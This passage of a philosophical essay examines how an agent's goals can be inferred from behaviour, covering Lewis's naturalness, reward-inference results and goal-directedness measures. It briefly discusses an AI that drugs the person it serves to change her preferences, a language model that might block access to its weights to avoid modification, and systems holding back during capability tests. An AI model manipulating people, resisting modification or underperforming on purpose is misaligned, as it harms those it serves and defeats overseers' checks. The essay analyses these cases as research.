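The invariance theorem limits how much an explanation's complexity can vary between languages, but the limit is a constant that may be large. Armstrong and Mindermann call what makes a language reasonable "a long-standing open problem". They require only that a language express their six basic operations briefly, and the shorter of two explanations in one such language can be the longer in another. Lewis had a candidate for the right language. He measured the length of definitions written in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. If facts about the world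 determine which properties these are, nobody has to choose the basic terms.

### What a privileged language would fix

Williams suggests that Lewis's language might contain words for "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to", variables, punctuation, and perhaps a few more logical terms. All its other words name perfectly natural properties. A formula defines a property if, in every possible case, it applies to exactly the things that have the property.

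Lewis could use this to reject a rigged language in which the intended pair has a one-bit name, because that language has a basic word for something that isn't basic. The privileged language would also settle some close cases. If one explanation is shorter in Python and its rival is shorter in LISP, only their lengths in the privileged language would count.

We still have to decide how to measure length. Counting connectives works only if the language has a fixed stock of them, since a complicated new connective that joined 25 sentences could make a long formula short. Williams suggests that Lewis could call some logical operations more natural than others, but this extends naturalness well beyond the properties that physicists study.

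The absurd pairs stay short because the operations that build them come from logic and arithmetic. Suppose "is at least as great as" is a basic term. The greedy planner takes an action a such that, for every action b, R(s, a) ≥ R(s, b). The anti-greedy planner takes an action a such that, for every action b, R(s, b) ≥ R(s, a). These formulas are equally long, so it wouldn't help to declare one direction of comparison more natural than the other. Lewis couldn't drop "not" or "every" either, because he needs them to state most laws and definitions.

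Propositions 7 and 8 therefore hold for definitions in this language as they do for programs.

### Health in the vocabulary of physics

The woman at dinner presumably wants to be healthy, to see her friends and to have enough money. Nobody knows how to define these things in terms of mass, charge and distance. Williams admits to having no idea what such a definition would look like even for shoes or string. Money may be even harder to define, because coins, banknotes and bank records have little in common physically. They all count as money because of the role they play in people's dealings. Dorr and Hawthorne observe in *Naturalness* that Lewis often treated properties defined by a role as highly unnatural.

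A desire's long definition is not a problem when the rival desire's definition contains it. However long it takes to define a long life, "long life unless one was born on a Monday" takes longer. But a rival defined in different terms can have a much shorter definition. Suppose it takes a million symbols to define health and only a hundred to define "containing an even number of electrons". An interpreter who preferred shorter desires would conclude that the woman wants to contain an even number of electrons, and by Theorem 1 some planner would make this fit her behavior. An interpreter who rejected only severely unnatural desires would do better, but any limit low enough to exclude elaborate nonsense might also exclude health.

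The language of physics probably makes Conjecture 9 more plausible too. In that language, the shortest description of the woman's policy may well describe only her body, since the laws of nature determine the rest. An account that also mentions health and friendship needs extra symbols to define them.

### Three ways to avoid the long definitions

Williams considers three ways to keep something like eligibility without defining everything in terms of microphysics.

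*Macronaturalism* adds perfectly natural properties at larger scales. On this view, biologists and geologists also discover real resemblances, causes and laws, so some of their terms are as basic as those of physics. A definition of health could then start from cells and organs. But "shoe", "money" and most everyday verbs would still need definitions. And if biology can supply basic terms, perhaps psychology can too. If "desires" were a basic term, there would simply be a fact about what the woman desires, and Lewis would have given up trying to explain desire in other terms.

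Macronaturalism also has problems unrelated to interpretation. Many of Lewis's followers hold that natural properties can vary independently of one another. If macronaturalism is true, it should then be possible for something to match a living cell particle for particle but differ from it biologically, which is hard to believe. As Williams complains, macronaturalism changes the fundamental structure of the whole world to solve a problem about one small part of it.

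*Comparative naturalism* takes "more natural than" as basic instead of explaining it by the length of a property's definition. This fits the examples people use to introduce the idea, such as green and grue, and it works even if physics has no bottom level. But Lewis also used the perfectly natural properties to explain what makes two things duplicates, and a later attempt to do this with comparisons alone had more problems.

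A ranking by naturalness alone also provides no numbers. Three interpretations can beat one another in a circle, as in the example of food, company and sleep, and an interpreter has no lengths to add up. A simplicity prior needs numbers too, because 2^(−K) has no value unless K is a number. A defender of naturalness could also take numerical degrees of it as basic, but would then be assuming much of what Lewis had hoped to explain.

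*Parochial eligibility* keeps the definitions but writes them in another language, such as English. "Health", "friend" and "money" then take one word each, but what someone wants may depend on who interprets them. Williams asks why the language should be English and not French or Mandarin, or English as it might have been. If French speakers apply *vert* to slightly bluer things than English speakers call green, the word presumably means a slightly bluer color, but a measure based on English favors interpreting it as green. Creatures in a very different environment might think about things for which English has no words. And since an English speaker can refer to almost anything as "that", even an absurd content might take only one word.

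How much the arbitrariness matters depends on what the theory has to explain. The philosopher Hartry Field once argued that nobody would accept a mere list as an account of chemical valence. He later held that such a list is objectionable only if the property it defines explains something. Williams allows that the reference of individual words may explain nothing, in which case a list could be good enough. This defense is less promising for desires, which seem to explain what people do and which Lewis took to be causes of behavior.

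An engineer could accept a parochial measure more easily, since a machine that serves people may as well use their concepts. In English, "what she wants, and the mistakes she makes" describes the intended pair in eight words, so Conjecture 9 might be false in that language. But "the opposite of what she wants" is also short, and the eight-word description helps only a machine that can already infer from someone's behavior what she wants, which the observer couldn't do.

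### How an absurd interpretation can win

Lewis's original measure has a worse problem than long definitions. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams argues that it would give absurd meanings to people's words in some possible worlds. The target is reference magnetism, the simplified theory of language in *Putnam's Paradox*, with people's platitudes as the theory that has to come out true. The argument goes as follows:

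1. Collect all the platitudes a community accepts, such as that some things are dogs and some are not. Suppose they are consistent, and that they allow for there being only finitely many things, say n.
2. By a theorem of the logician Leon Henkin, any consistent theory of the relevant kind has a *model*, which is a set of objects and an assignment of words to them that makes every sentence true. Any n objects will do, so let them be the numbers from 0 to n − 1. For the two platitudes about dogs, 0 and 1 are enough. If "dog" applies to 0 and not to 1, something is a dog and something is not.
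3. Since there are finitely many numbers, one can say what each word applies to by listing them. All the lists together have some finite length, m.
4. On the sensible interpretation, "dog" applies to dogs. To state this interpretation in Lewis's language, one has to define dogs, and everything else people talk about, in terms of perfectly natural properties. Let k be the total length.
5. Imagine a world just like ours from the quarks up, except that quarks consist of smaller particles. The perfectly natural properties now belong to those particles, so k is larger. The community accepts the same platitudes, so m stays the same.
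6. Add more layers of particles until k exceeds m. Both interpretations make the platitudes true, but the one on which "dog" applies to a number is now more eligible.

With absurdly small figures, suppose m is 10,000, k starts at 4,000, and each layer adds 1,000. The numerical interpretation wins after seven layers.

The lists would be enormous, and this interpretation wins only because the sensible definitions are even longer. Some third interpretation might beat both, but Williams needs only to claim that no sensible interpretation ranks first. The people in such a world would behave as we do, among things that look like ours, but their words would not refer to those things.

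Williams adds that we can't be confident our own world is different, since m and k are both huge and nobody knows which is larger. This seems less secure than the rest of the argument, because most people accept that every number has a larger one after it. Our own platitudes may therefore require infinitely many things, in which case the lists would never end. Williams replies that we can consider a more cautious community. That is enough to raise a problem for Lewis, whose theory should work for them too, but it doesn't show that the argument applies to our own words. It still might if someone could describe an infinite model briefly without listing everything, and a footnote on defining such models within arithmetic suggests this may be possible.

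The argument also assumes that all perfectly natural properties lie at the bottom level, which macronaturalists deny. It leaves open whether Lewis's own theory of language, which relies on conventions about whole sentences, has the same problem.

### How far the comparison with degenerate pairs goes

One can build the numerical interpretation from the platitudes alone, without relying on the sensible one, just as one can build the degenerate pairs from the policy.

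Extra layers of particles affect the two cases differently, though. The lists of numbers stay the same length, but a degenerate pair contains the woman's policy. Defining that policy requires defining eating and hunger, and those definitions also get longer, whichever compatible pair one describes. The two interpretations of "dog" have no such part in common, and the difference in their lengths can grow without limit.

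The result about degenerate pairs is stronger than Williams's in that the proof of Proposition 7 needs no imaginary particles. But it needs Conjecture 9, which is unproven, to guarantee that a degenerate pair beats the intended one, whereas Williams can always add another layer to get his result.

The comparison works best when an interpreter scores only desires and ignores planners. The desire for nothing stays short in every world, while the desire for health gets longer with each layer. In the earlier example, an interpreter who rejected desires longer than 500 symbols kept the woman's intended reward function, which took 300. If each layer adds 100 symbols, he has to reject it after three layers, even though she could notice no change in her life.

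The sign-flipped pair is parasitic, like the exchange of Billy and the Taj Mahal. Williams points out that a symmetry may allow such an exchange without adding length. In the complex numbers, for example, replacing the imaginary unit i with −i throughout keeps every true equation true. Perhaps it does no harm if mathematicians' use of "i" doesn't settle which of the two it names. Goals and planners have a similar symmetry, but there the choice matters a great deal, because it could determine whether a machine feeds the woman or starves her.

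### Can one ranking do everything Lewis wanted?

So far we have assumed a single ranking of properties to build the language from. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims Lewis made about naturalness. For example, he thought that the perfectly natural properties fix all the other facts, that sharing a natural property makes things similar, and that natural properties have short definitions and are easy to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne describe many reasons to doubt that any one ranking fits all eleven claims, though they don't endorse these doubts.

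One conflict between naturalness and length concerns negation. A property and its negation differ in length by a single symbol, but they can differ greatly in naturalness. Given three things, each extremely unlike the other two, at least two must either share the property or share its negation. So if sharing a natural property makes things similar, the property and its negation can't both be even moderately natural. This might seem to offer a way to tell a goal from its opposite.

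An interpreter could therefore try to break the tie between the woman's real goal and its opposite by using similarity. But he would no longer be measuring simplicity in a language, and similarity might not favor the right goal, since people who eat only when hungry don't obviously resemble one another more than people who eat only when full. Dorr and Hawthorne also suggest removing the conflict by letting similarity depend on the total naturalness of all the properties that things share. A property and its negation could then both be natural.

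Another conflict concerns which terms should be basic. Lewis thought that things are duplicates if they and their parts match in all perfectly natural respects. Since duplicates presumably can't differ in mass, the obvious solution is to count every exact mass as perfectly natural, including a mass of 4.183748 grams. But a law relating mass to force would then have to list infinitely many masses. Likewise, a desire to be lighter than one's sister would take an infinite list to express, while a desire to weigh exactly 61.30482 kilograms would take one word. Adding "lighter than" to the basic terms would shorten the list, but Lewis wanted no basic term to be redundant.

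Dorr and Hawthorne also sketch another way to apply naturalness to desires. An interpreter could ask whether a natural relation connects members of the agent's species with the beliefs and desires they supposedly have, rather than whether each desire has a natural content. A strange desire would then be acceptable if something correspondingly strange in the agent's head explained it. This gives the interpreter relations to rank by naturalness even if, as Stalnaker objected, behavior contains no predicates.

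But it may also readmit R_π, the goal of doing exactly what one does, which eligibility had excluded for the woman. The rule "Every agent wants to do whatever its own policy prescribes" covers every species and makes every action the best one available. It is the same for everyone, so it stays short however complicated a particular agent's behavior is. An interpreter would need charity, or some further demand on inner states, to reject it.

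There may also be several equally good sets of basic terms. In topology, mathematicians can start with open regions and define closed ones, or do the reverse, and Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be embarrassing to insist that only one choice is correct. Similarly, one well-known system of Euclidean geometry has two basic terms and another has only one. If several languages are equally privileged, close comparisons of simplicity can again depend on which language we use.

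Choosing a measure raises the same difficulty. Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be compatible with Lewis's view to score a definition by the size of the smallest Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that prints it. This would bring naturalness very close to Kolmogorov complexity, but someone would have to choose a standard design for the machines, and physics is unlikely to determine which one.

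### Why should naturalness matter?

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has asked why naturalness should matter. Suppose someone ranks grue above green and calls the properties at the top of her ranking "schnatural". If Lewis objects that grue isn't natural, she can reply that green isn't schnatural. Lewis needs a reason to favor natural properties over schnatural ones that doesn't depend on the word "natural".

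One answer is that natural properties matter because they play certain roles, such as making things similar and figuring in laws, and schnatural properties don't. This is a good answer if one ranking of properties fills all these roles, but if different rankings fill different roles, it doesn't settle which one an interpreter of desires should use.

Naturalness might also help explain why some expectations are reasonable. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that a reasonable person's initial probabilities might be an average of many probability functions, with more weight on the more natural ones. (A single function could be natural and still prevent learning. For example, someone who relied on one that treats every coin as fair would learn nothing from a long run of heads.) This average is much like a simplicity prior, and it could explain why people should expect emeralds to stay green. But this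 supports relying on naturalness when making predictions, and the compatible pairs all make the same predictions, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Theodore Sider, who defends a notion close to Lewis's, holds that it is better to think in terms that match the world's structure. Dorr and Hawthorne agree that learning whether neutrinos have mass seems more valuable than memorizing a telephone directory, but they doubt that using unnatural concepts is bad in itself. Even if Sider is right, his claim is about what is worth believing, not what people want. The woman at dinner may care more about her friends' telephone numbers than about neutrinos, and if she does, an interpreter who assumed otherwise would misunderstand her.

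Lewis could also agree with Williams that naturalness matters to interpretation for the same reason it matters to laws of nature, which is that it is part of what makes any theory simple. But a standard that works for laws may not work for desires. If physicists discovered that quarks have parts, the definition of health in Lewis's language would get longer, but nobody would take this as a reason to doubt that the woman wants to be healthy.

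## What besides behavior and simplicity could settle an agent's goals?

Assumptions about an agent's mistakes, facts about its inner workings and a view of what it has reason to want can help settle its goals, but each relies on judgments that can't be derived from behavior. Some researchers instead ask whether treating a system as if it had a goal makes it easier to predict. That test can rule out attributing a goal to a robot that merely twitches, but it can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

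### Assuming something about the mistakes

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal normative assumptions would let an observer learn everything else from data. There is a lot of room between assuming that people are rational apart from random slips, which is too strong, and assuming only that simple explanations are more probable, which is too weak.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One of their examples is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would say he underestimated the work, but an observer who allows only for random slips can't distinguish him from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer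 who thinks the student cares too much about the short term might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the student's planner, whatever it was. By Theorem 1 this can't work without further assumptions, so they considered three:

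- The person plans in the same way in similar situations.
- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

The first is not enough alone, because always succeeding at one goal looks like always failing at the opposite goal. They combined it with either the second or the third.

They tested the method on simulated agents that moved around random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The twelve agents were an optimal one, five with a bias such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. In each experiment, the observer inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations and then planned the best route based on those inferred rewards. The score is the true reward earned on that route, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

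| Where the network's planner came from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Imitating a noisily rational agent | 79.7% |
| Learning from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Starting near optimal, then learning planner and goals together | 86.4% |
| Learning planner and goals together from nothing | 2.6% |

The last method learned almost nothing useful about the goals, yet it predicted actions best. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. Its planner and rewards together predicted actions well, but the rewards were nearly useless for doing better than the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, and assuming that the agent was close to optimal removed most of it.

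The networks were poor planners, though. An exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal agent, while the network trained on known goals recovered 86.9%. The exact program also recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% from the five biased agents without noise, although it didn't account for their biases. Most of these agents presumably still reached the best square, which was enough to reveal its location. But the program recovered only 8.7% from the noisy version of the optimal agent. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but that the networks' inaccuracy reduced performance by more than this learning improved it. They left open whether better networks would change this, and they had no data from real people, whose true goals would not have been available to check the answers against.

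Methods from 2025 and 2026 instead use more specific information, such as examples of behavior labeled with the right goal, or a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. Mistakes can also be informative if the observer knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole and two rewards, worth 1 and 4. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't learn anything about them from its behavior. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows the agent is optimistic can then tell which reward it prefers.

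An observer could also measure an agent's abilities separately. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method of this kind by Tom Everitt and others. It uses controlled tests to estimate a system's abilities, works out the best that a system with those abilities could do at a larger task, and compares this with what the system actually does. If the system does much worse, it may be unwilling to do better and not merely unable. This helps to separate goals from mistakes, but only if the system was trying during the tests, because a system that held back would seem to lack the ability.

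### Why a small doubt can matter

A machine may act on a wrong goal even if its assumptions make that goal improbable. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a machine that can manipulate the person it serves.

Suppose the machine could give the woman at dinner a drug that makes her love wearing hats. Her complete policy, which includes what she would do after taking the drug, fits two accounts. On one, the drug overrides what she wants. On the other, she is rational throughout and, once drugged, wants to wear hats. The machine gives the second account a probability of only 5%.

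Without the drug, suppose she would earn 60 points over the rest of her life on either account. With it, she would earn 100 points on the second account, since hats are easy to come by, and 58 on the first, since wearing them hardly interferes with her dinners. The expected total with the drug is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 58 = 60.1,

so a machine that maximizes expected reward gives her the drug. In this example it would refrain only if the probability of the second account were below about 4.8%. The general condition is that the new goal is easy to satisfy and does little harm to the old one, and a machine free to choose the new goal would look for one like that.

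Knowing her real goal for certain wouldn't fully solve the problem. If she is not perfectly rational, the machine can achieve that goal better than she can by taking over her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet represent self-determination. A designer who wants the machine to respect her self-determination would have to add another normative assumption.

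### Looking at the inner workings

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which facts about how an agent works could settle what its behavior leaves open. Alice is playing poker with Bob. Her two kings and the five shared cards give her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money.

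Perhaps she wants the money. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling could serve either. To decide between them, an observer could look at the algorithm Alice uses:

| | Algorithm for money | Algorithm for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behavior |
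| Calls if that chance is | Above one half | Below one half |

The first algorithm calls because her cards are strong. The second calls because Bob's confidence suggests that he has the tens.

These two algorithms would act differently in other situations. If Bob had been playing timidly, the first would still call and the second would fold. Watching Alice longer could therefore show which of the two she was using, and in practice her friends would probably soon know what she wanted. But as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people who judge Alice in this way are already making a great many normative assumptions.

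The main difficulty is that the names in the algorithm have to mean what they seem to mean. Suppose a programmer takes the algorithm for money and changes every "chance of winning" label to "chance of losing". The algorithm still runs the same steps and makes the same decisions, but now it reads as if Alice calls when she expects to lose. The new label is obviously wrong, because the number goes up when her cards are good. But an observer who points this out is relying on what the number tracks, and a brain has no labels to begin with. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, which is how symbols inside an agent get their meaning.

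Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. On an informational theory, roughly, Alice's number is about winning because it carries information about winning. On a teleosemantic theory, it is about winning because carrying that information is its function.

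Suppose one of these theories is right, and the number in Alice's algorithm is her estimated chance of winning. An observer could still claim that she wants to lose and calls by mistake whenever she is likely to win. But nothing in the algorithm corresponds to a wish to lose or causes such mistakes. If an agent can have only those goals that some inner state represents or carries out, the observer is wrong. With this restriction, inner workings can count against a sign-flipped pair, which simplicity could not do. But the restriction is itself a principle of interpretation, much like Lewis's requirement that desires play the right causal role, and we cannot derive it from the algorithm.

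Another reason to look inside trained AI models is that we can't tell from behavior alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues proved this, and also showed that a system's behavior doesn't always determine its model of the world.

One of the more direct attempts so far to find goals inside models is a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera, which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss. Xu and Rivera compared models trained on sparse and dense signals. A sparse signal might arrive only when a mouse reaches some cheese, while a dense one might score every step on the way. They then trained classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs, and treated the marks of sparse training as signs of goal-directedness. This measures whether a model resembles others that someone has already counted as having goals. Even a perfect classifier of this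 kind would not show whether the mouse was trying to reach the cheese or avoid it.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem of how finely to divide goals. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or only claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

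That conclusion seems too strong for these examples. An observer may be unable to say exactly where the mouse's interest in cheese ends and still be right that it isn't trying to starve. Similarly, a box of chocolates may have no exact value to the woman at dinner but is clearly worth more than a dollar to her. Finer distinctions do matter for some purposes. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a language model that might try to block outside access to its weights, and its developers could need to know whether it would do this always or only when someone was about to change the weights.

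### Asking whether a goal helps prediction

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's point that every behavior fits some utility function, but thought it missed a connection between maximizing utility and having a goal. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposes that a system has a goal if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer. "Best" could mean quickest, as when looking for a good move predicts a chess program's next move faster than working through its source code by hand. It could also mean shortest, so that a system has a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behavior works by modeling it as a maximizer.

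The twitching robot fails this test. One program predicts its behavior by printing "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one with the highest utility, using a utility function that rewards only the movements the robot actually makes. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more. If the pattern of twitches is complicated, both programs have to include it, so the second still has no advantage.

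Shah replied that he had suggested something similar, and that it was a useful account of what people mean by a goal. But he thought it couldn't support a warning about dangerous AI, because many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer, but it has less force against the version about the shortest program. That version has other problems, since nobody can compute the shortest program, and a search for it could find something that fits neither description. Another commenter complained that finding out whether a system is best modeled as a maximizer requires working out how it behaves, and that anyone who can do this could directly check whether it would deceive people.

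In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by how it responds to its inputs and an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A network that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

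They tested the calculation on a triangle that moved around a small grid with four balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and chose the best move some fraction of the time. Orseau and colleagues gave the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability and compared how well they predicted the triangle's path:

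| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four, and running in circles was not among them. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The calculation favored a device if agents had to keep the same goal, but strongly favored an agent if they could occasionally switch.

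Orseau and colleagues also considered allowing every computable goal and device, with shorter descriptions more probable, and ran into a version of the problem with simplicity priors. A device can contain a program that computes what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. The evidence for an agent can't grow beyond that limit, however long the observer watches. Penalizing slow programs weakens this effect but may create the opposite problem. The scheme doesn't count planning against agents, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal's description twice. That may be sensible, but it affects which systems count as agents.

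None of this distinguishes a goal from its opposite. In the earlier example, a small robot turned toward its charger 20 times out of 20. The formula that Orseau and colleagues use treats every frequency of choosing the best action, from 0 to 100%, as equally probable in advance. If the robot wants to reach the charger, it chose the better of two actions every time, and the formula gives its record a probability of 1/21. If it wants to avoid the charger, it never chose the better action, and the probability is also 1/21. Random turns would produce this record about one time in a million, so the record favors a goal over random turning by about 50,000 to 1, but it doesn't show which of the two goals the robot has.

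A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), explicitly builds in the same symmetry. It scores a system by how much better than random guessing an observer can predict its behavior by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. To assume as little else as possible, the measure uses the most random policy that achieves each level of success.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Let reaching the cheese have a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The models in question choose the cheese with probability

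e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how strongly the mouse pursues it. The model that predicts best has β = log 2, which gives 80%. Its average log probability is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible.

Suppose instead that the mouse hates cheese, with a utility of −1 for reaching it and +1 for missing it. The best model now has β = −log 2, but it still predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves the score unchanged.

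They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than a random one would. The mouse would then score 0.19 for wanting cheese and −0.19 for hating it. This gives the sensible answer, but it does so by assuming that a system does better than chance at what it wants. Shah and colleagues made a stronger form of this assumption when they started their planner near optimal.

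MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't automatically exclude the twitching robot either. Shah's utility function for the robot predicts every movement perfectly, so the robot gets the highest possible score. To exclude it, the observer has to ask about a more limited set of goals. For example, if the twitching can't affect whether the robot reaches its charger, the robot scores 0 for that goal.

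Rajcic and Søgaard add that the measure becomes hard to use when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walking away from it. The second may be bluffing, or it may have a bad sense of smell. To tell which, the first has to guess how the second reasons, including what the second expects the first to do. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Even without this difficulty, the first mouse would have to know what the second wanted before it could judge the detour to be a mistake.

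### Asking what the agent has reason to want

Robert Williams, who argued that eligibility can favor absurd interpretations, offers an alternative in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). In his view, the right interpretation is the one on which the agent responds well to its reasons. This standard is a *substantive* form of charity because it requires more than consistency. An agent whose actions always suit its beliefs and desires may still believe things against the evidence or want things that nobody has reason to want.

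Like Lewis's charity, it rules out the sign-flipped account of the woman at dinner and the perverse account of her attitude to the distant islanders, because she has no reason to starve herself or to want strangers to suffer.

The standard can also help with Alice, even though both of her possible aims are reasonable. On the second account, she has to believe that Bob probably holds the two tens, although she started with odds of 989 to 1 against this. His confident play justifies that belief only if he would be at least 989 times as likely to play that way with the tens as without them. Few players are so easy to read, and unless Bob is one of them, Alice's beliefs are more reasonable if she wants money. This favors the account on which she wants money, but it is far from conclusive, because people in love do sometimes misjudge the odds.

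The standard is harder to apply to an agent whose aims really are bad. Suppose a cook puts arsenic in a guest's soup. A charitable interpreter might say that she wants to cure him and believes the arsenic is medicine. If she has read the label, this interpretation gives her a better aim but a less reasonable belief, so the interpreter has to decide which failing counts for more. An interpreter who counts bad aims as much worse than unreasonable beliefs will treat every murderer as well-meaning but mistaken, while one who gives bad aims very little weight no longer rules out the perverse accounts.

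She may also hold beliefs that no evidence could correct, such as that people who die of arsenic go somewhere better. An interpreter who adds this belief can give her a kind motive without contradicting anything she has seen. The belief is still unreasonable, and Williams can reject it for that reason, but then the interpreter has to judge how unreasonable it is compared with wanting someone dead, which her behavior doesn't settle.

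Alien aims also raise the question of whose reasons count. Imagine a machine trained to get as many clicks as possible that now fills the internet with lurid headlines. If every agent has the same reasons, the machine has little reason to want clicks for their own sake. The most charitable interpretation may then be that it wants to inform people but is wrong about what informs them. An engineer who believed this might try to correct the machine with better information, which it would use to get more clicks. If a machine's reasons depend instead on what it already wants, an interpreter can't use those reasons to find out what it wants.

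Lewis's version of charity, which makes allowances for an agent's training, suggests an answer. An interpreter could expect a machine rewarded for clicks in training to want clicks, however pointless that is. This is probably the best approach for such a machine, but it replaces a question about good reasons with a question about causes. It also assumes that training produces the aim it rewards, when the machine might have learned to want something else that happened to bring clicks during training.

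An interpreter of a language model first has to decide whether it has any desires. Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether such models have inner representations and whether they have dispositions to act, so behavior is only part of their evidence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that language models are like printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding any content of their own. They argue that even a new sentence from a model might inherit its meaning from human text, but they also think that cases in which models seem to refer to new things are a problem for the view. If the view is right, a chatbot's remark that it wants to help is no more evidence of a desire than the same remark in a novel. An interpreter who applied charity to the chatbot's words would find reasonable aims,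 but they would belong to the people who wrote the text it learned from.
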